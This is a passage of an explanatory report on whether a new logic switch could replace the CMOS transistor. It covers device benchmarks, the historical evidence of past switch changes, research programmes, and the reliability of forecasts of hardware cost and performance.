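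The method starts with a device's capacitance C, its supply voltage V and the current I it carries when on. Its switching time is CV/I and its switching energy is CV². The method then adds a wire 300 nanometres long. The wire's capacitance is about 38 attofarads (38 × 10⁻¹⁸ farads), almost exactly that of the benchmark's transistor, so even a very short wire matters as much as the switch. The method calculates the delay and energy of a NAND gate from the device and wire together, and those of an adder from its NAND gates.

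The table shows these steps for high-performance CMOS at 0.73 volts and for a tunnel transistor made from indium arsenide and gallium antimonide at 0.4 volts. Energies are in attojoules (aJ), and 1,000 aJ make one femtojoule (fJ).

| Step | Calculation | CMOS | Tunnel transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device delay | CV/I | 0.25 ps | 0.33 ps |
| Device energy | CV² | 19.6 aJ | 3.9 aJ |
| Wire delay | 0.7 × CV/I, with the wire's C | 0.18 ps | 0.35 ps |
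| Wire energy | CV², with the wire's C | 20.2 aJ | 6.1 aJ |
| NAND delay | 0.8 × device + wire | 0.38 ps | 0.61 ps |
| NAND energy | 1.6 × device + wire | 51.6 aJ | 12.3 aJ |
| 32-bit adder delay | 32 × 7 NAND delays | 84 ps | 138 ps |
| 32-bit adder energy | 32 × 1.5 NAND energies | 2.48 fJ | 0.59 fJ |

The fixed factors, such as 0.8 and 1.6, come from simulations of transistor circuits. An adder made of devices that switch in a quarter of a picosecond takes 84 picoseconds to add two numbers, because each bit has to wait for the carry from the bit before it. The tunnel transistor uses a fifth as much energy as the ordinary one, but the wires raise that ratio to about a quarter for the adder.

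### The results of 2012

Energy alone is a poor basis for a ranking, because designers can usually save energy by accepting a slower circuit. Researchers therefore often use the energy-delay product, which is the energy of an operation multiplied by the time it takes. Lower is better. The last column below follows from the adder figures of Nikonov and Young:

| Device | Supply voltage | Adder area (µm²) | Delay (ps) | Energy (fJ) | Energy-delay product, CMOS = 1 |
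|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance CMOS | 0.73 | 63 | 84 | 2.48 | 1 |
| Tunnel transistor (two materials) | 0.4 | 84 | 138 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| BisFET (paired charges in graphene) | 0.6 | 102 | 508 | 3.00 | 7.3 |
| Spin-wave device | 0.1 | 2.1 | 12,084 | 0.26 | 15 |
| All-spin logic | 0.01 | 2.1 | 26,261 | 20.78 | 2,600 |

The spin-wave device sends signals between magnets as waves of spin. It uses about a tenth as much energy as CMOS, but takes 12 nanoseconds to do one addition, enough time for a 2-gigahertz processor to complete 24 cycles. All-spin logic, in which a current of spins through copper switches the next magnet, is slower and uses more energy than the spin-wave device. This is mainly because it needs a steady current to switch its magnets, which wastes energy as heat, while the spin-wave device uses a voltage.

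The magnetic adders are very small because a single majority gate can compute an adder's carry bit, which is 1 when at least two of three input bits are 1. However, the area figure excludes the transistors that drive the magnets, which are assumed to fit underneath.

### A comparison at equal power

The energy-delay product does not show how much work a chip can do before it gets too hot, so Nikonov and Young also calculated how many additions per second each device could do on one square centimetre using at most 10 watts.

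At 63 square micrometres each, about 1.6 million CMOS adders fit on a square centimetre. Each can do 11.9 billion additions per second, which makes 1.9 × 10¹⁶ in total. At 2.48 fJ per addition, they would give off about 47 watts. To stay within 10 watts, the chip has to slow down or leave space between its adders, and can then do only

10 W ÷ 2.48 fJ ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁵ additions per second.

The tunnel transistor's larger and slower adders can do 8.6 × 10¹⁵ additions per second at full speed, and they give off only 5.1 watts. At equal power and area, the tunnel transistor therefore does 2.1 times as much work as high-performance CMOS. No other device in the study beat high-performance CMOS on this measure.

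The result depends on the limit of 10 watts per square centimetre, which Nikonov and Young called somewhat arbitrary. Above about 21 watts per square centimetre, CMOS does more additions in the same area, because the tunnel transistor is already running at full speed. An AI chip such as Blackwell gives off roughly 60 watts per square centimetre, though that figure isn't directly comparable because it covers the whole chip, while the 10-watt limit leaves out long wires and the clock. The tunnel transistor's advantage may disappear where cooling is good and space is expensive. It looks better if electricity limits a data centre, because it could match the full speed of the CMOS chip with 2.2 times the area and about 11 watts instead of 47.

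The calculation also puts CMOS at a slight disadvantage, because it keeps the supply at 0.73 volts even when the chip has to slow down, whereas a designer would lower the voltage. At 0.5 volts, the energy per addition would fall to about 1.2 fJ, and 10 watts would be enough for 8.6 × 10¹⁵ additions a second, the same as for the tunnel transistor. This would work if the adders kept at least 46 per cent of their speed and leakage stayed low. The only low-voltage CMOS in the benchmark runs at 0.3 volts and takes 31 nanoseconds per addition, so the study does not cover the most useful range, between 0.3 and 0.73 volts.

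### Later benchmarks

Nikonov and Young (2015), in *Benchmarking of Beyond-CMOS Exploratory Devices for Logic Integrated Circuits*, added to the comparison more devices, the power a circuit uses while idle, and an arithmetic logic unit, the part of a processor that does arithmetic and logic. Tunnel transistors remained the leading low-power option.

Pan and Naeemi of Georgia Tech updated this work in *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications* (2017). They report that in the earlier results only a few devices could beat CMOS on energy-delay product in a 32-bit arithmetic logic unit, and that magnetic devices were projected to be orders of magnitude worse. Their own results ranked the devices in broadly the same order. The best tunnel transistor was a new design in which electrons tunnel between two layers of 2D material. Better materials and structures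 improved several magnetic devices, but the magnets still switched too slowly.

Pan and Naeemi calculated the time and energy needed to send a bit along a 100-micrometre wire, with amplifying stages along the way. Magnetic devices fell further behind charge-based ones than they did in arithmetic, where majority gates help them.

Under a power limit, however, slow devices could catch up through deep pipelining, in which a circuit starts the next calculation as soon as its first stage is free. High-performance CMOS gains little from this at 10 watts per square centimetre, because heat already limits it. Low-power devices produce less heat and can do more work within the limit. With pipelining, most of the charge-based devices and three magnetic ones did more additions per second than CMOS, the best result for new switches in any of these benchmarks. Pipelining doesn't make any single addition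 faster, so the result applies only to calculations that don't have to wait for each other's results, such as the separate multiplications in a matrix product.

The ranking has not changed much since, partly because nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison. In its 2023 roadmap, IEEE again reported that tunnel devices have limited advantages and that most other candidates are worse than CMOS in energy, delay or both. The roadmap's chart has the same caption as the one in the 2018 edition, IRDS (2018), so the comparison probably dates from 2017. IEEE concluded that nobody had yet identified a new device that could compete with the CMOS transistor.

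Comparisons published in 2026 mostly cover one new device each. *Magnetic Field-Mediated Superconducting Logic* (2026) covers a wider range of circuits than most, from a single adder to a complete RISC-V processor with 2 kilobytes of memory. But its CMOS version uses an open 130-nanometre process, which is older than the 90-nanometre generation of the mid-2000s. Any advantage would be much smaller against a modern chip, though superconducting devices also have coarse features and might improve too. *Solid-state transcapacitor, a new gain element for logic, memory and interconnects* (2026) compares a proposed amplifying device with formulas for a single CMOS inverter. Neither comparison fits directly into the older rankings, which cover only digital electronic and magnetic logic and so also leave out optical processors and memristor crossbars.

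### Projected devices and real transistors

Nikonov and Young assumed that every device would work as intended, and they cautioned against expecting their figures to be accurate to better than a factor of two. They expected comparisons between devices to be more accurate than the absolute values, but the tunnel transistor's 2.1-fold advantage at equal power is still close to that factor of two.

The assumed currents are a bigger problem. For the tunnel transistor in the tables, Nikonov and Young used a simulated current of 500 microamps per micrometre of width. The measured silicon and indium selenide device described earlier carried about 0.3. Delay in the benchmark is inversely proportional to current, so at the measured current an addition would take about 230 nanoseconds instead of 138 picoseconds. A circuit more than a thousand times slower would be of little use, even with low energy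 per addition.

Some devices might not work at all. The original proposal for the BisFET predicted that its charges would pair up even above room temperature, but later calculations put the limit for pairing far below 1 kelvin. The benchmark still evaluates the device at 300 kelvin.

The figures for magnetic devices leave out the circuits that read the magnets, and also the losses in supplying power at voltages as low as 10 millivolts. At 100 millivolts, which Nikonov and Young considered more realistic, devices that switch magnets with a current would use ten times as much energy. All-spin logic, already the worst device in the table above, is one of these.

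Revisions have sometimes changed the results greatly. Pan and Naeemi found that a better way of timing the BisFET's power supply would cut its switching energy by a factor of 32, but leakage would then become its largest use of energy. A more realistic model of another graphene device reduced the ratio between its on and off currents tenfold. In 2012, a tunnel transistor made from a narrow graphene ribbon had the lowest energy-delay product of all, slightly below that of the tunnel transistor in the tables. By 2017, Pan and Naeemi had dropped it and other devices for poor performance and lack of research activity.

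CMOS has kept improving since the 2012 benchmark, which assumed 60 nanometres between neighbouring contacts. On imec's roadmap, the gate pitch is already 48 nanometres at N2 and falls to 42 around 2030. The tunnel transistor is projected to cut the energy per addition by a factor of 4.2. The energy efficiency of AI chips has been improving by 29 to 40 per cent a year, and at that rate it would rise by the same factor in four to six years. A new device could share some of these gains, because many come from chip design. But a device that takes fifteen years to develop will have to beat the transistors available by then.

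The choice of baseline also matters in any one year. *Spin-Orbit Logic with Magnetoelectric Nodes* compared 32-bit adders made from MESO, Intel's magnetic device, and other candidates. It found that the MESO adder was about as fast as one made from low-power CMOS at 0.3 volts and used less energy. In the 2012 benchmark, an adder made from 0.3-volt CMOS was about 370 times slower than one made from high-performance CMOS. Matching the slower circuit could be enough for a small sensor, but it would not show that MESO could replace the transistors in a fast processor.

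### Do new devices need new circuits?

Supporters of new devices argue that these tests favour the transistor because engineers have spent decades designing circuits around it. IEEE makes the same point about binary logic and conventional processor designs. A device that makes a poor NAND gate might do well as part of a larger function, such as a multiplier. Because magnets need no power to keep their state, a magnetic chip could switch off when idle and restart at once. Nikonov and Young did not measure this advantage, and they thought using it would require new circuits.

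The argument is only partly right about the adder. The benchmark lets magnetic devices build their adders from majority gates instead of copying transistor circuits. Addition suits these gates unusually well, so a wider set of tests could make magnetic logic look either better or worse.

The best evidence for new circuits comes from a test on cellular neural networks. In such a network, each cell repeatedly adds up weighted signals from other cells, usually nearby ones, until the network settles into a pattern. Pan and Naeemi required the network to recall stored patterns correctly 90 per cent of the time from inputs with 10 per cent noise. Digital CMOS needs many separate multiplications and additions for each step, while analogue CMOS needs an amplifier for every neuron and every connection. A single magnet can add up the signals by itself, so magnetic devices came much closer to the best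 results than they did in arithmetic.

The predicted gain was still modest. *Beyond-CMOS Non-Boolean Logic Benchmarking*, by Pan and Naeemi, predicted an energy-delay product up to three times better for devices that compute by moving the boundary between two magnetic regions. IEEE thinks a specialised processor made with a new technology would probably have to perform about ten times as well as its CMOS version to justify the effort. The test also used 4-bit weights and about 30 connections per cell. Pan and Naeemi note that cellular networks can form part of the convolutional networks used for images, but the result is little guide to performance on large language models, which depend on very large matrix multiplications and on moving data to and from memory.

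Transistors can benefit from new circuits too, as the adiabatic gates described earlier show. The gates saved the most energy at 100 megahertz, but Łukowski and colleagues found that their energy-delay product was best at 7.94 gigahertz and 0.6 volts, so a circuit's best speed can depend on the measure used. A fair test would compare the best circuit for a new device with the best circuit for a transistor, at the speed and power the job requires.

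Nikonov and Young expected future chips to consist mostly of CMOS, with a few other devices for specialised functions. This was a conjecture rather than a calculated result, but it fits IEEE's expectation that new devices will serve first as specialised cores. The speed-up of the whole system would then depend on how much of the work the new devices could do. If they did half of it ten times as fast, the system would finish in 55 per cent of the original time, making it only 1.8 times as fast.

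## Do past changes of switch give reason to expect another?

Past changes of switch are weak evidence that another will come, and weaker evidence that it will come soon. Since computing power began to grow quickly in the 1940s, computers have made only one complete change of switch, from vacuum tubes to transistors. Most of the growth since then has come from improving the transistor.

### The case for a successor

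In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) made the best-known case that new technology will keep computing power growing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 famous calculators and computers of the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays (switches in which an electromagnet moves a contact), vacuum tubes, transistors, and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Computing per dollar rose throughout, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

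In Kurzweil's account, each technology follows an S-shaped curve. It improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off as engineers use up its potential. For example, engineers made vacuum tubes smaller until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and then transistors took over. A chain of such curves looks like one continuous exponential. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

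He also proposed a mechanism. Engineers use computers to design better computers, so they learn faster when they have more computing power. Let V be computing per dollar and N the amount spent on computing. Knowledge then grows in proportion to N × V, and if V is proportional to knowledge,

growth rate of V = a × N

where a is a constant. If spending stays the same, V grows exponentially. If spending rises, the growth rate rises too.

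In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, drew a similar chart of 150 computers and looked more closely at how engineers had got past earlier limits. He recalled that in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that progress would soon end. The details were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them, and chips seemed about to produce too much heat. Instead, progress sped up. Solutions had existed in laboratories for years, and companies paid to develop them once they were needed. Moravec thought the same would happen again, and named single-electron transistors, which move a few electrons at a time, as one contender. He expected them to work at room temperature once they shrank to about 10 nanometres.

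*Device and Architecture Outlook for Beyond CMOS Switches* attributes the last two changes of switch to power consumption, which gives the argument some physical support. Vacuum tubes and mechanical switches were reaching their power limits in the late 1940s, when the first transistors appeared. These were bipolar transistors, in which a small current controls a larger one. Field-effect transistors replaced them in most chips in the late 1980s, again because they used less power. Heat is also the main problem with today's transistors, so on this view the industry is due for another change.

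### When fast growth began

The economist William Nordhaus compiled a longer and more careful series in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which estimates the cost of computation for 253 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. Because no single test suits all of them, he linked several measures, from the time needed for an addition to modern benchmark programs. As a check, he had an ordinary PC do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The PC was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand according to an older formula based on arithmetic alone, and 410 billion times as powerful according to his linked index. These figures are very close for a comparison that spans a century and a half of changing measures.

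Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, but nearly all of the decline came after 1944. Nordhaus reports logarithmic rates of decline. The table converts them into yearly growth in computing per dollar, the form used earlier for price-performance. For example, a logarithmic decline of 45 per cent a year means a dollar buys e^0.45 = 1.57 times as much computing each year.

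| Period | Growth in computing per dollar, per year | Main technology |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Hand calculation, mechanical and electromechanical machines |
| 1945–55 | 57% | Vacuum tubes |
| 1955–65 | 53% | Vacuum tubes, then transistors |
| 1965–75 | 44% | Transistors |
| 1975–85 | 24% | Microprocessors |
| 1985–95 | 110% | Microprocessors |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | Microprocessors |

The table supports Kurzweil on one important point, that a change of switch can happen without interrupting the trend. Growth continued at nearly the same rate while transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

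Nordhaus's estimates do not support a century of steady acceleration. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 would have multiplied computing per dollar by about 10,000, but at Nordhaus's rates it grew by a factor of about 12. Moravec claimed a thousandfold gain in speed over hand calculation by 1940, while Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold gain. Differences in method may explain part of the gap, since Nordhaus also counts running costs. He also warns that estimates for early machines vary by up to a factor of three. The two more optimistic charts, Moravec's and Kurzweil's, are not independent, because *Exponential Growth of Computing*, the notes to a later version of Kurzweil's chart, lists Moravec's data among its sources.

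Computing per dollar grew fast throughout the period after 1945, but its growth slowed for three decades and then jumped in the mid-1980s. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. The slowest and fastest decades both fell in the era of the microprocessor, which used field-effect transistors from the start. At Nordhaus's rates, computing per dollar rose about 240,000-fold in the thirty years to 1975, while computers went from tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and about 12 million-fold in the next 31 years, without any comparable change.

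Since then, growth has been slower, at 33 per cent a year for graphics processors from 2006 to 2021 and about 49 per cent for AI chips since 2023. This is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's equation, because the world now spends far more on computing than it did in the 1990s. He forecast that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. An H100 delivers about 8 × 10¹³ 8-bit operations per second for each $1,000 of its price. Even allowing for inflation, that is less than a hundredth of the forecast, and closing the gap would take more than eleven years of growth at 49 per cent.

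### How many changes of switch were there?

Kurzweil counts four changes of technology. The last, from separate transistors to integrated circuits, was a new way of making and connecting transistors, not a new switch. Two others, from electromechanical calculators to relays and from relays to vacuum tubes, took place before fast growth began or just as it was beginning, so they could not have sustained it. That leaves one change of switch that could have, from tubes to transistors, and perhaps a second, the later change from bipolar to field-effect transistors, which Kurzweil does not list.

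One or two past cases can prove little, as Laplace's rule of succession shows. After s successes in n trials, the rule estimates the chance that the next trial will succeed as (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). This is 50 per cent before any trials, 67 per cent after one success, 75 per cent after two, and 83 per cent after Kurzweil's four. The end of Dennard scaling could also count as a failed trial, because no new switch took over, and two successes with one failure give 60 per cent. The formula assumes that all the trials are alike, which is doubtful here, and it doesn't estimate when another change would come.

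Choosing the cases in hindsight also makes the record look better than it was. A chart of famous computers includes the switches that were widely adopted, but not failed rivals such as the tunnel diode and the Josephson junction. Anyone who picked a particular replacement for the transistor in 1970 would probably have been wrong.

The successful switches also worked long before computers needed them. Vacuum tubes had amplified radio signals for decades before anyone built an electronic computer. Physicists demonstrated the transistor in 1947, and it entered computers between 1953 and 1956, while tubes were still in wide use. Intel sold a microprocessor made of field-effect transistors in 1971, more than fifteen years before such transistors replaced most bipolar ones. Today's candidates are in a weaker position because the problem of falling voltage is already twenty years old and, in the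 comparisons described earlier, few of them beat the transistor even in theory.

Moravec's story about the 1970s is better evidence that the transistor can keep improving than that a new switch will replace it. The solutions he lists include light of a shorter wavelength, a more precise way of implanting impurities, lower voltages and better insulators, all of which improved the existing switch. His own candidate for a successor, the single-electron transistor, could have been adopted by now, since lithography machines can print details as small as 8 nanometres, but it does not appear on imec's roadmap.

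Kurzweil might answer that he promised only a new technology, which need not be a new switch. Manufacturers now stack memory and logic, as he expected. But even with stacked transistors, density doubles only about every seven years on imec's roadmap, and much of the recent growth came from chip design instead. The history is therefore better evidence that engineers will find some way to improve price-performance than that they will find another switch.

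### The search since 2005

The Nanoelectronics Research Initiative (NRI), which had a target date of about 2020, was the most organised attempt to find a successor to the transistor. Industry working groups had studied the problem since 2001, and six US chip companies signed up in March 2005. Its four main university centres took different approaches. For example, the centre led from Los Angeles worked on electron spin, and the one led from Notre Dame worked on tunnelling and small magnets.

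The initiative was small for such an ambitious goal. Welser (2008), who directed the NRI, told Congress in *Hearing on the Transfer of National Nanotechnology Initiative Research Outcomes* that companies contributed just over $5 million a year, while they gave universities about $60 million through other research consortia. He said the industry and the standards agency NIST would add $18.5 million over five years. Energy Daily, reporting on plans for what appears to be the same initiative, put US chipmakers' total research and development spending at about $15 billion a year, so companies were spending about 0.03 per cent of that on this search.

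The NRI lasted until 2019. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, it produced 3,362 publications and 62 patent applications from 63 academic institutions, and involved 330 faculty members and 700 students. It also produced many of the devices in the benchmarks, including the BisFET, but no replacement for the transistor. In 2023, three years after the target date, IEEE concluded that nobody had yet identified a device able to compete with CMOS.

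The aim had already broadened by then. The first agreement with NIST covered "developing the next logic switch". NIST reported that under the second, researchers would also study new circuits and devices that combine logic with memory. The successor programme, nCORE, which began with more than $60 million of public and private money, looked beyond conventional computer designs as well as beyond CMOS. Industry leaders had also become vague about what would follow CMOS. In 2016, Intel's head of manufacturing said that chips would move beyond it but declined to say which technology would come next or when (Merritt, 2016, *Moore's Law Goes Post-CMOS*).

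In fifteen years of modestly funded work, the researchers tried most of the obvious physical alternatives to charge, so they would probably have found an easy replacement if there were one. A harder one may still exist. The need for a successor also turned out to be less urgent than expected. In 2008, Welser predicted that CMOS would improve for another ten to fifteen years, but manufacturers now have plans for it until about 2040.

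### From laboratory to factory

Even a successful device would need a long time to reach mass production. The last three major changes in chipmaking all kept the field-effect transistor, yet each took more than twenty years from its first demonstration:

| Technology | First demonstration | Mass production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinFET | 1989 | 2011 | 22 |
| Gate-all-around transistor | 1988 | 2022 | 34 |
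| EUV lithography | 1986 | 2019 | 33 |

The wait looks much shorter when measured from a version close to the final product. Researchers built FinFETs with very short gates in the late 1990s, about 13 years before production. In 2017, five years before production, they presented stacked nanosheets, the form of gate-all-around transistor that manufacturers now use. McLellan (2022), in *ITF USA*, reports that EUV took about nine years to go from the first prototype machine in 2010 to use in production, which he calls notoriously late. ASML and imec planned only three years between prototype and production for the next type of machine, High-NA, because it builds on the earlier EUV machines.

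These delays allow a rough estimate for a new switch. No candidate for general logic has yet reached the equivalent of the 2010 EUV machine or the 2017 nanosheet. If one did so by 2030, a wait of 5 to 13 years would put mass production between 2035 and 2043. Intel researchers published the idea for MESO in 2015, and the longer delay of 22 to 34 years from idea to mass production would put it between 2037 and 2049.

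A new switch would probably take longer than a new transistor shape, because designers would also need new circuits, new design software and compatible memory. A general replacement could therefore plausibly arrive around 2040 at the earliest, about when imec's roadmap expects channels made of 2D materials. Even the list that McLellan reproduces from imec under the heading "The Next Switch" contains only field-effect transistors. Specialised processors using a new switch could arrive years earlier, because they need to do only one job well and CMOS can handle the rest.

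The transistor took less than ten years to get from the laboratory into computers. But the computers of the 1950s needed only thousands of switches, and workers could test and replace them one at a time. A chip such as Nvidia's Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, which can't be replaced individually.

### A single jump or a new rate of growth

A new switch could be much better than the transistor and still not restore exponential growth. If price-performance grows at a rate g, a one-time improvement by a factor F is worth

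ln F ÷ ln(1 + g)

years of growth. At 49 per cent a year, a tenfold improvement is worth 5.8 years and a hundredfold one 11.5. The twofold advantage of the best tunnel transistor at equal power would be worth less than two, even if all of it reached the buyer as lower cost.

The long wait makes a single jump even less useful. If growth in price-performance falls to 21 per cent a year from 2026, the rate estimated earlier for Nvidia's chips without their one-off design gains, computing per dollar will have risen 14-fold by 2040. A switch ten times as good arriving that year would raise this to 144-fold, whereas growth at 49 per cent would have reached 266-fold. If growth instead falls to 10 per cent, the rate at which density rises on imec's roadmap, the total with the new switch is only 38-fold. In either case, computing per dollar falls further behind the 49 per cent trend after 2040 unless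 the new switch also improves quickly.

The transistor mattered so much because manufacturers could keep shrinking it. Field-effect transistors were slower than bipolar ones when they began to replace them, but they used less power and had decades of shrinking ahead. A successor could likewise start out behind. If it initially offered a tenth as much computing per dollar as CMOS, but improved by 49 per cent a year while CMOS improved by 10 per cent, it would catch up in less than eight years. It would need paying customers in the meantime, as the first transistors had among makers of hearing aids and portable radios.

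Few of the present candidates have such a path. Because of the limits described earlier, Josephson junctions, optical devices and relays have much less to gain from shrinking than the transistor had. Magnetic and tunnelling devices might have more room to shrink, but they still have to work well at their present size.

Physics would limit the new period of growth as well. The most efficient CMOS gates use nearly 400 times the minimum energy that a reliable switch needs when it erases information. If energy efficiency kept improving at the recent rate for AI chips, 29 to 40 per cent a year, even a new switch that could reach this minimum would allow only about 18 to 23 years of growth. Reversible circuits could use less than this minimum, but they would run more slowly.

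### Would more money change the outcome?

Supporters of a successor can reply that no earlier change of switch had so much money behind it. Moravec wrote, "Where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way." Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, one per cent of a year's spending would be $2.4 billion, almost 500 times what companies gave the NRI each year. The modest search of 2005 to 2019 may therefore be a poor guide to what a well-funded one could find. Data centres that can't get enough electricity also have a strong reason to pay extra for an efficient device. No buyer had that reason when transistors were improving in every respect at once.

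More money would probably help most with problems engineers already understand, such as making uniform materials, testing more designs and building pilot production lines. It would help less where the physics is unfavourable, as with the weak output of magnetic devices. The same demand also pays for better transistors, so a successor has to catch up with a technology that is itself improving faster. Companies that have invested in CMOS factories can expect a fairly safe return from the next node, while a new switch might never work.

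Another reply is that a successor does not have to replace the transistor all at once. Like IEEE, *Device and Architecture Outlook for Beyond CMOS Switches* expects new switches to start in specialised circuits alongside CMOS, and AI has created a huge market for such circuits. A new device could start in that market and spread to other tasks as it improved, much as field-effect transistors spread from early microprocessors to most other chips. This is the most plausible way for another change of switch to happen, but the device would first have to beat CMOS at matrix multiplication, as measured in a complete system.

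## How reliable are extrapolations of hardware progress?

Trends in computer hardware are good enough for planning a few years ahead. They are a much weaker guide over ten years, because the likely outcomes for a fast-improving technology differ by a factor of about a hundred. Detailed forecasts have tended to go wrong because people either missed the ways around an obstacle they thought would end progress or expected steady progress too soon.

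### Moore's law and Wright's law on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected the yearly cost and production of 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. Each record covers between 10 and 39 years. They used these records to test six formulas for how costs fall, of which two matter most here:

- Moore's law, in its general form, has cost falling exponentially with time: cost = B × e^(−mt).
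- Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, has cost falling with experience: cost = B × x^(−w), where x is the total number of units produced so far.

For each year in a cost record, Nagy and colleagues fitted the formulas to the earlier data only, forecast the later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. They dropped a formula combining the two laws from the comparison because it forecast very badly, although it fitted past data well. For the other formulas, the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 with each extra year of forecasting, so the error itself grew faster the further ahead they forecast.

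The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. If total production x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes Moore's law, with w = m ÷ g. For example, if total production doubles and cost halves every two years, both laws fit perfectly. If yearly production then levels off, cost still halves every two years under Moore's law, but under Wright's law the next three halvings take 2.9, 5.8 and 11.5 years.

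Sales of AI chips have risen steeply for as long as we have good data, so we can't tell from the data how fast price-performance would improve if sales stopped growing. A forecast also isn't much more reliable when Moore's law and Wright's law agree on it, because *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

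### Progress as a random walk

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived an error range for cost forecasts by treating progress as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount μ, the trend, plus a random shock of typical size K. Shocks are permanent, so after one that raises the cost, the trend continues from the higher level.

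Suppose a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the error in the logarithm is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the true trend. The second term dominates when the record is short. For a ten-year forecast from three years of data, the second term is 33 and the first is 10. The growth rate of 49 per cent a year for AI chips since 2023 comes from a similarly short record.

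Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of costs. The squared errors were about twice as large as expected, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. They therefore let a share θ of each year's shock carry over into the next, which changes the variance to

K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] ÷ (1 + θ²)

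With θ = 0.63, this matched the errors well at nearly all horizons.

For transistors, the data give a trend of −0.50 a year and a K of 0.24, from 38 years of costs and therefore 37 changes. For a ten-year forecast:

1. τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100 ÷ 37 ≈ 12.7
2. The square bracket is −1.26 + 2.62 × 12.7 ≈ 32.
3. Dividing by 1 + θ² ≈ 1.40 gives 23. The square root is 4.8, and multiplying by K gives a standard deviation of 1.15.

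The central forecast is that cost falls by a factor of about 148 (e⁵). Two standard deviations either way is a factor of about 10 (e^2.3), so the 95 per cent range runs from a 15-fold to a 1,500-fold fall.

The table also shows the calculation for DRAM and for the price-performance of graphics processors, which grew by 33 per cent a year from 2006 to 2021. The noise for graphics processors is an estimate. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically, with K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate of improvement.

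| Technology | Trend per year | K | Yearly changes | Central forecast for ten years | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 37 | 148× | 15× to 1,500× |
| DRAM | 0.45 | 0.38 | 36 | 90× | 2.3× to 3,500× |
| Graphics processors | 0.29 | 0.24 | 15 | 17× | 1.3× to 230× |

For graphics processors, even near-stagnation falls just inside the range.

### When the trend itself breaks

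By this calculation, the chance that transistors would get no cheaper for ten years is less than one in 10,000, yet this may have happened. *The Transistor Cliff*, a 2023 article in Asterisk, reproduces estimates from International Business Strategies in which the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and was back at about its 2005 level by the 3-nanometre generation. Intel disputed such figures in 2017, but even a slow decline would fall outside the range.

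Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but argue that breaks are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. Their results support this for technologies in general. But most of the 53 technologies they studied are chemicals whose costs fell by less than about 10 per cent a year, and few were probably as close to a physical limit as the transistor is now. Their random-walk model also does not account for such limits.

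The choice of technologies also makes the method look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which ones to leave out. Even the remaining technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast at long horizons, though the difference was not significant for forecasts of up to 11 years.

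Extrapolating from past prices can't yet give any forecast for a post-transistor switch, because there are no past prices: nobody sells such a switch for general logic.

### A limit for graphics processors

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) allows for physical limits by building them into its model, which uses data on 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Out of 21 candidate features, transistor size and the number of cores (small processing units that work in parallel) were enough to explain almost all of the growth in speed.

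The model extends both trends until each reaches a limit. Transistors stop shrinking somewhere between about 0.7 and 3 nanometres, where the lower figure is roughly the size of a silicon atom. Designers can still add cores after that by using fewer transistors in each, but not many fewer than 600,000, the fewest in any past design. Across 1,000 runs with different limits and trends, the median dates for reaching the two limits were 2030 and 2033. In these runs, progress ended between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second on 32-bit numbers.

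The predicted numbers look reasonable so far. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra does 8 × 10¹³ such operations per second, just below the predicted range. The leading chip's speed has grown by 27 per cent a year since the P100 of 2016. At this rate, it would reach 10¹⁴ around 2026 and 10¹⁵ around 2036.

For AI, however, the forecast uses the wrong measure, because it leaves out matrix units. With them, Blackwell Ultra already does 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1.5 × 10¹⁶ on 4-bit ones. The second figure is 15 times the top of the forecast's range for where progress would end.

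Epoch AI's reason for predicting an end to this growth is also doubtful. Its model used the names of manufacturing generations, or nodes, as a proxy for transistor size, because the names had closely tracked the smallest dimension in past data. But imec's A7 node, nominally 0.7 nanometres, will have a gate pitch of 42 nanometres, and three more nodes follow it on the roadmap. Chipmakers plan to reach these nodes mainly by stacking transistors, and the model explicitly excludes three-dimensional designs. The predicted dates may still be about right for 32-bit speed, but for other reasons.

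### The memory limit that did not hold

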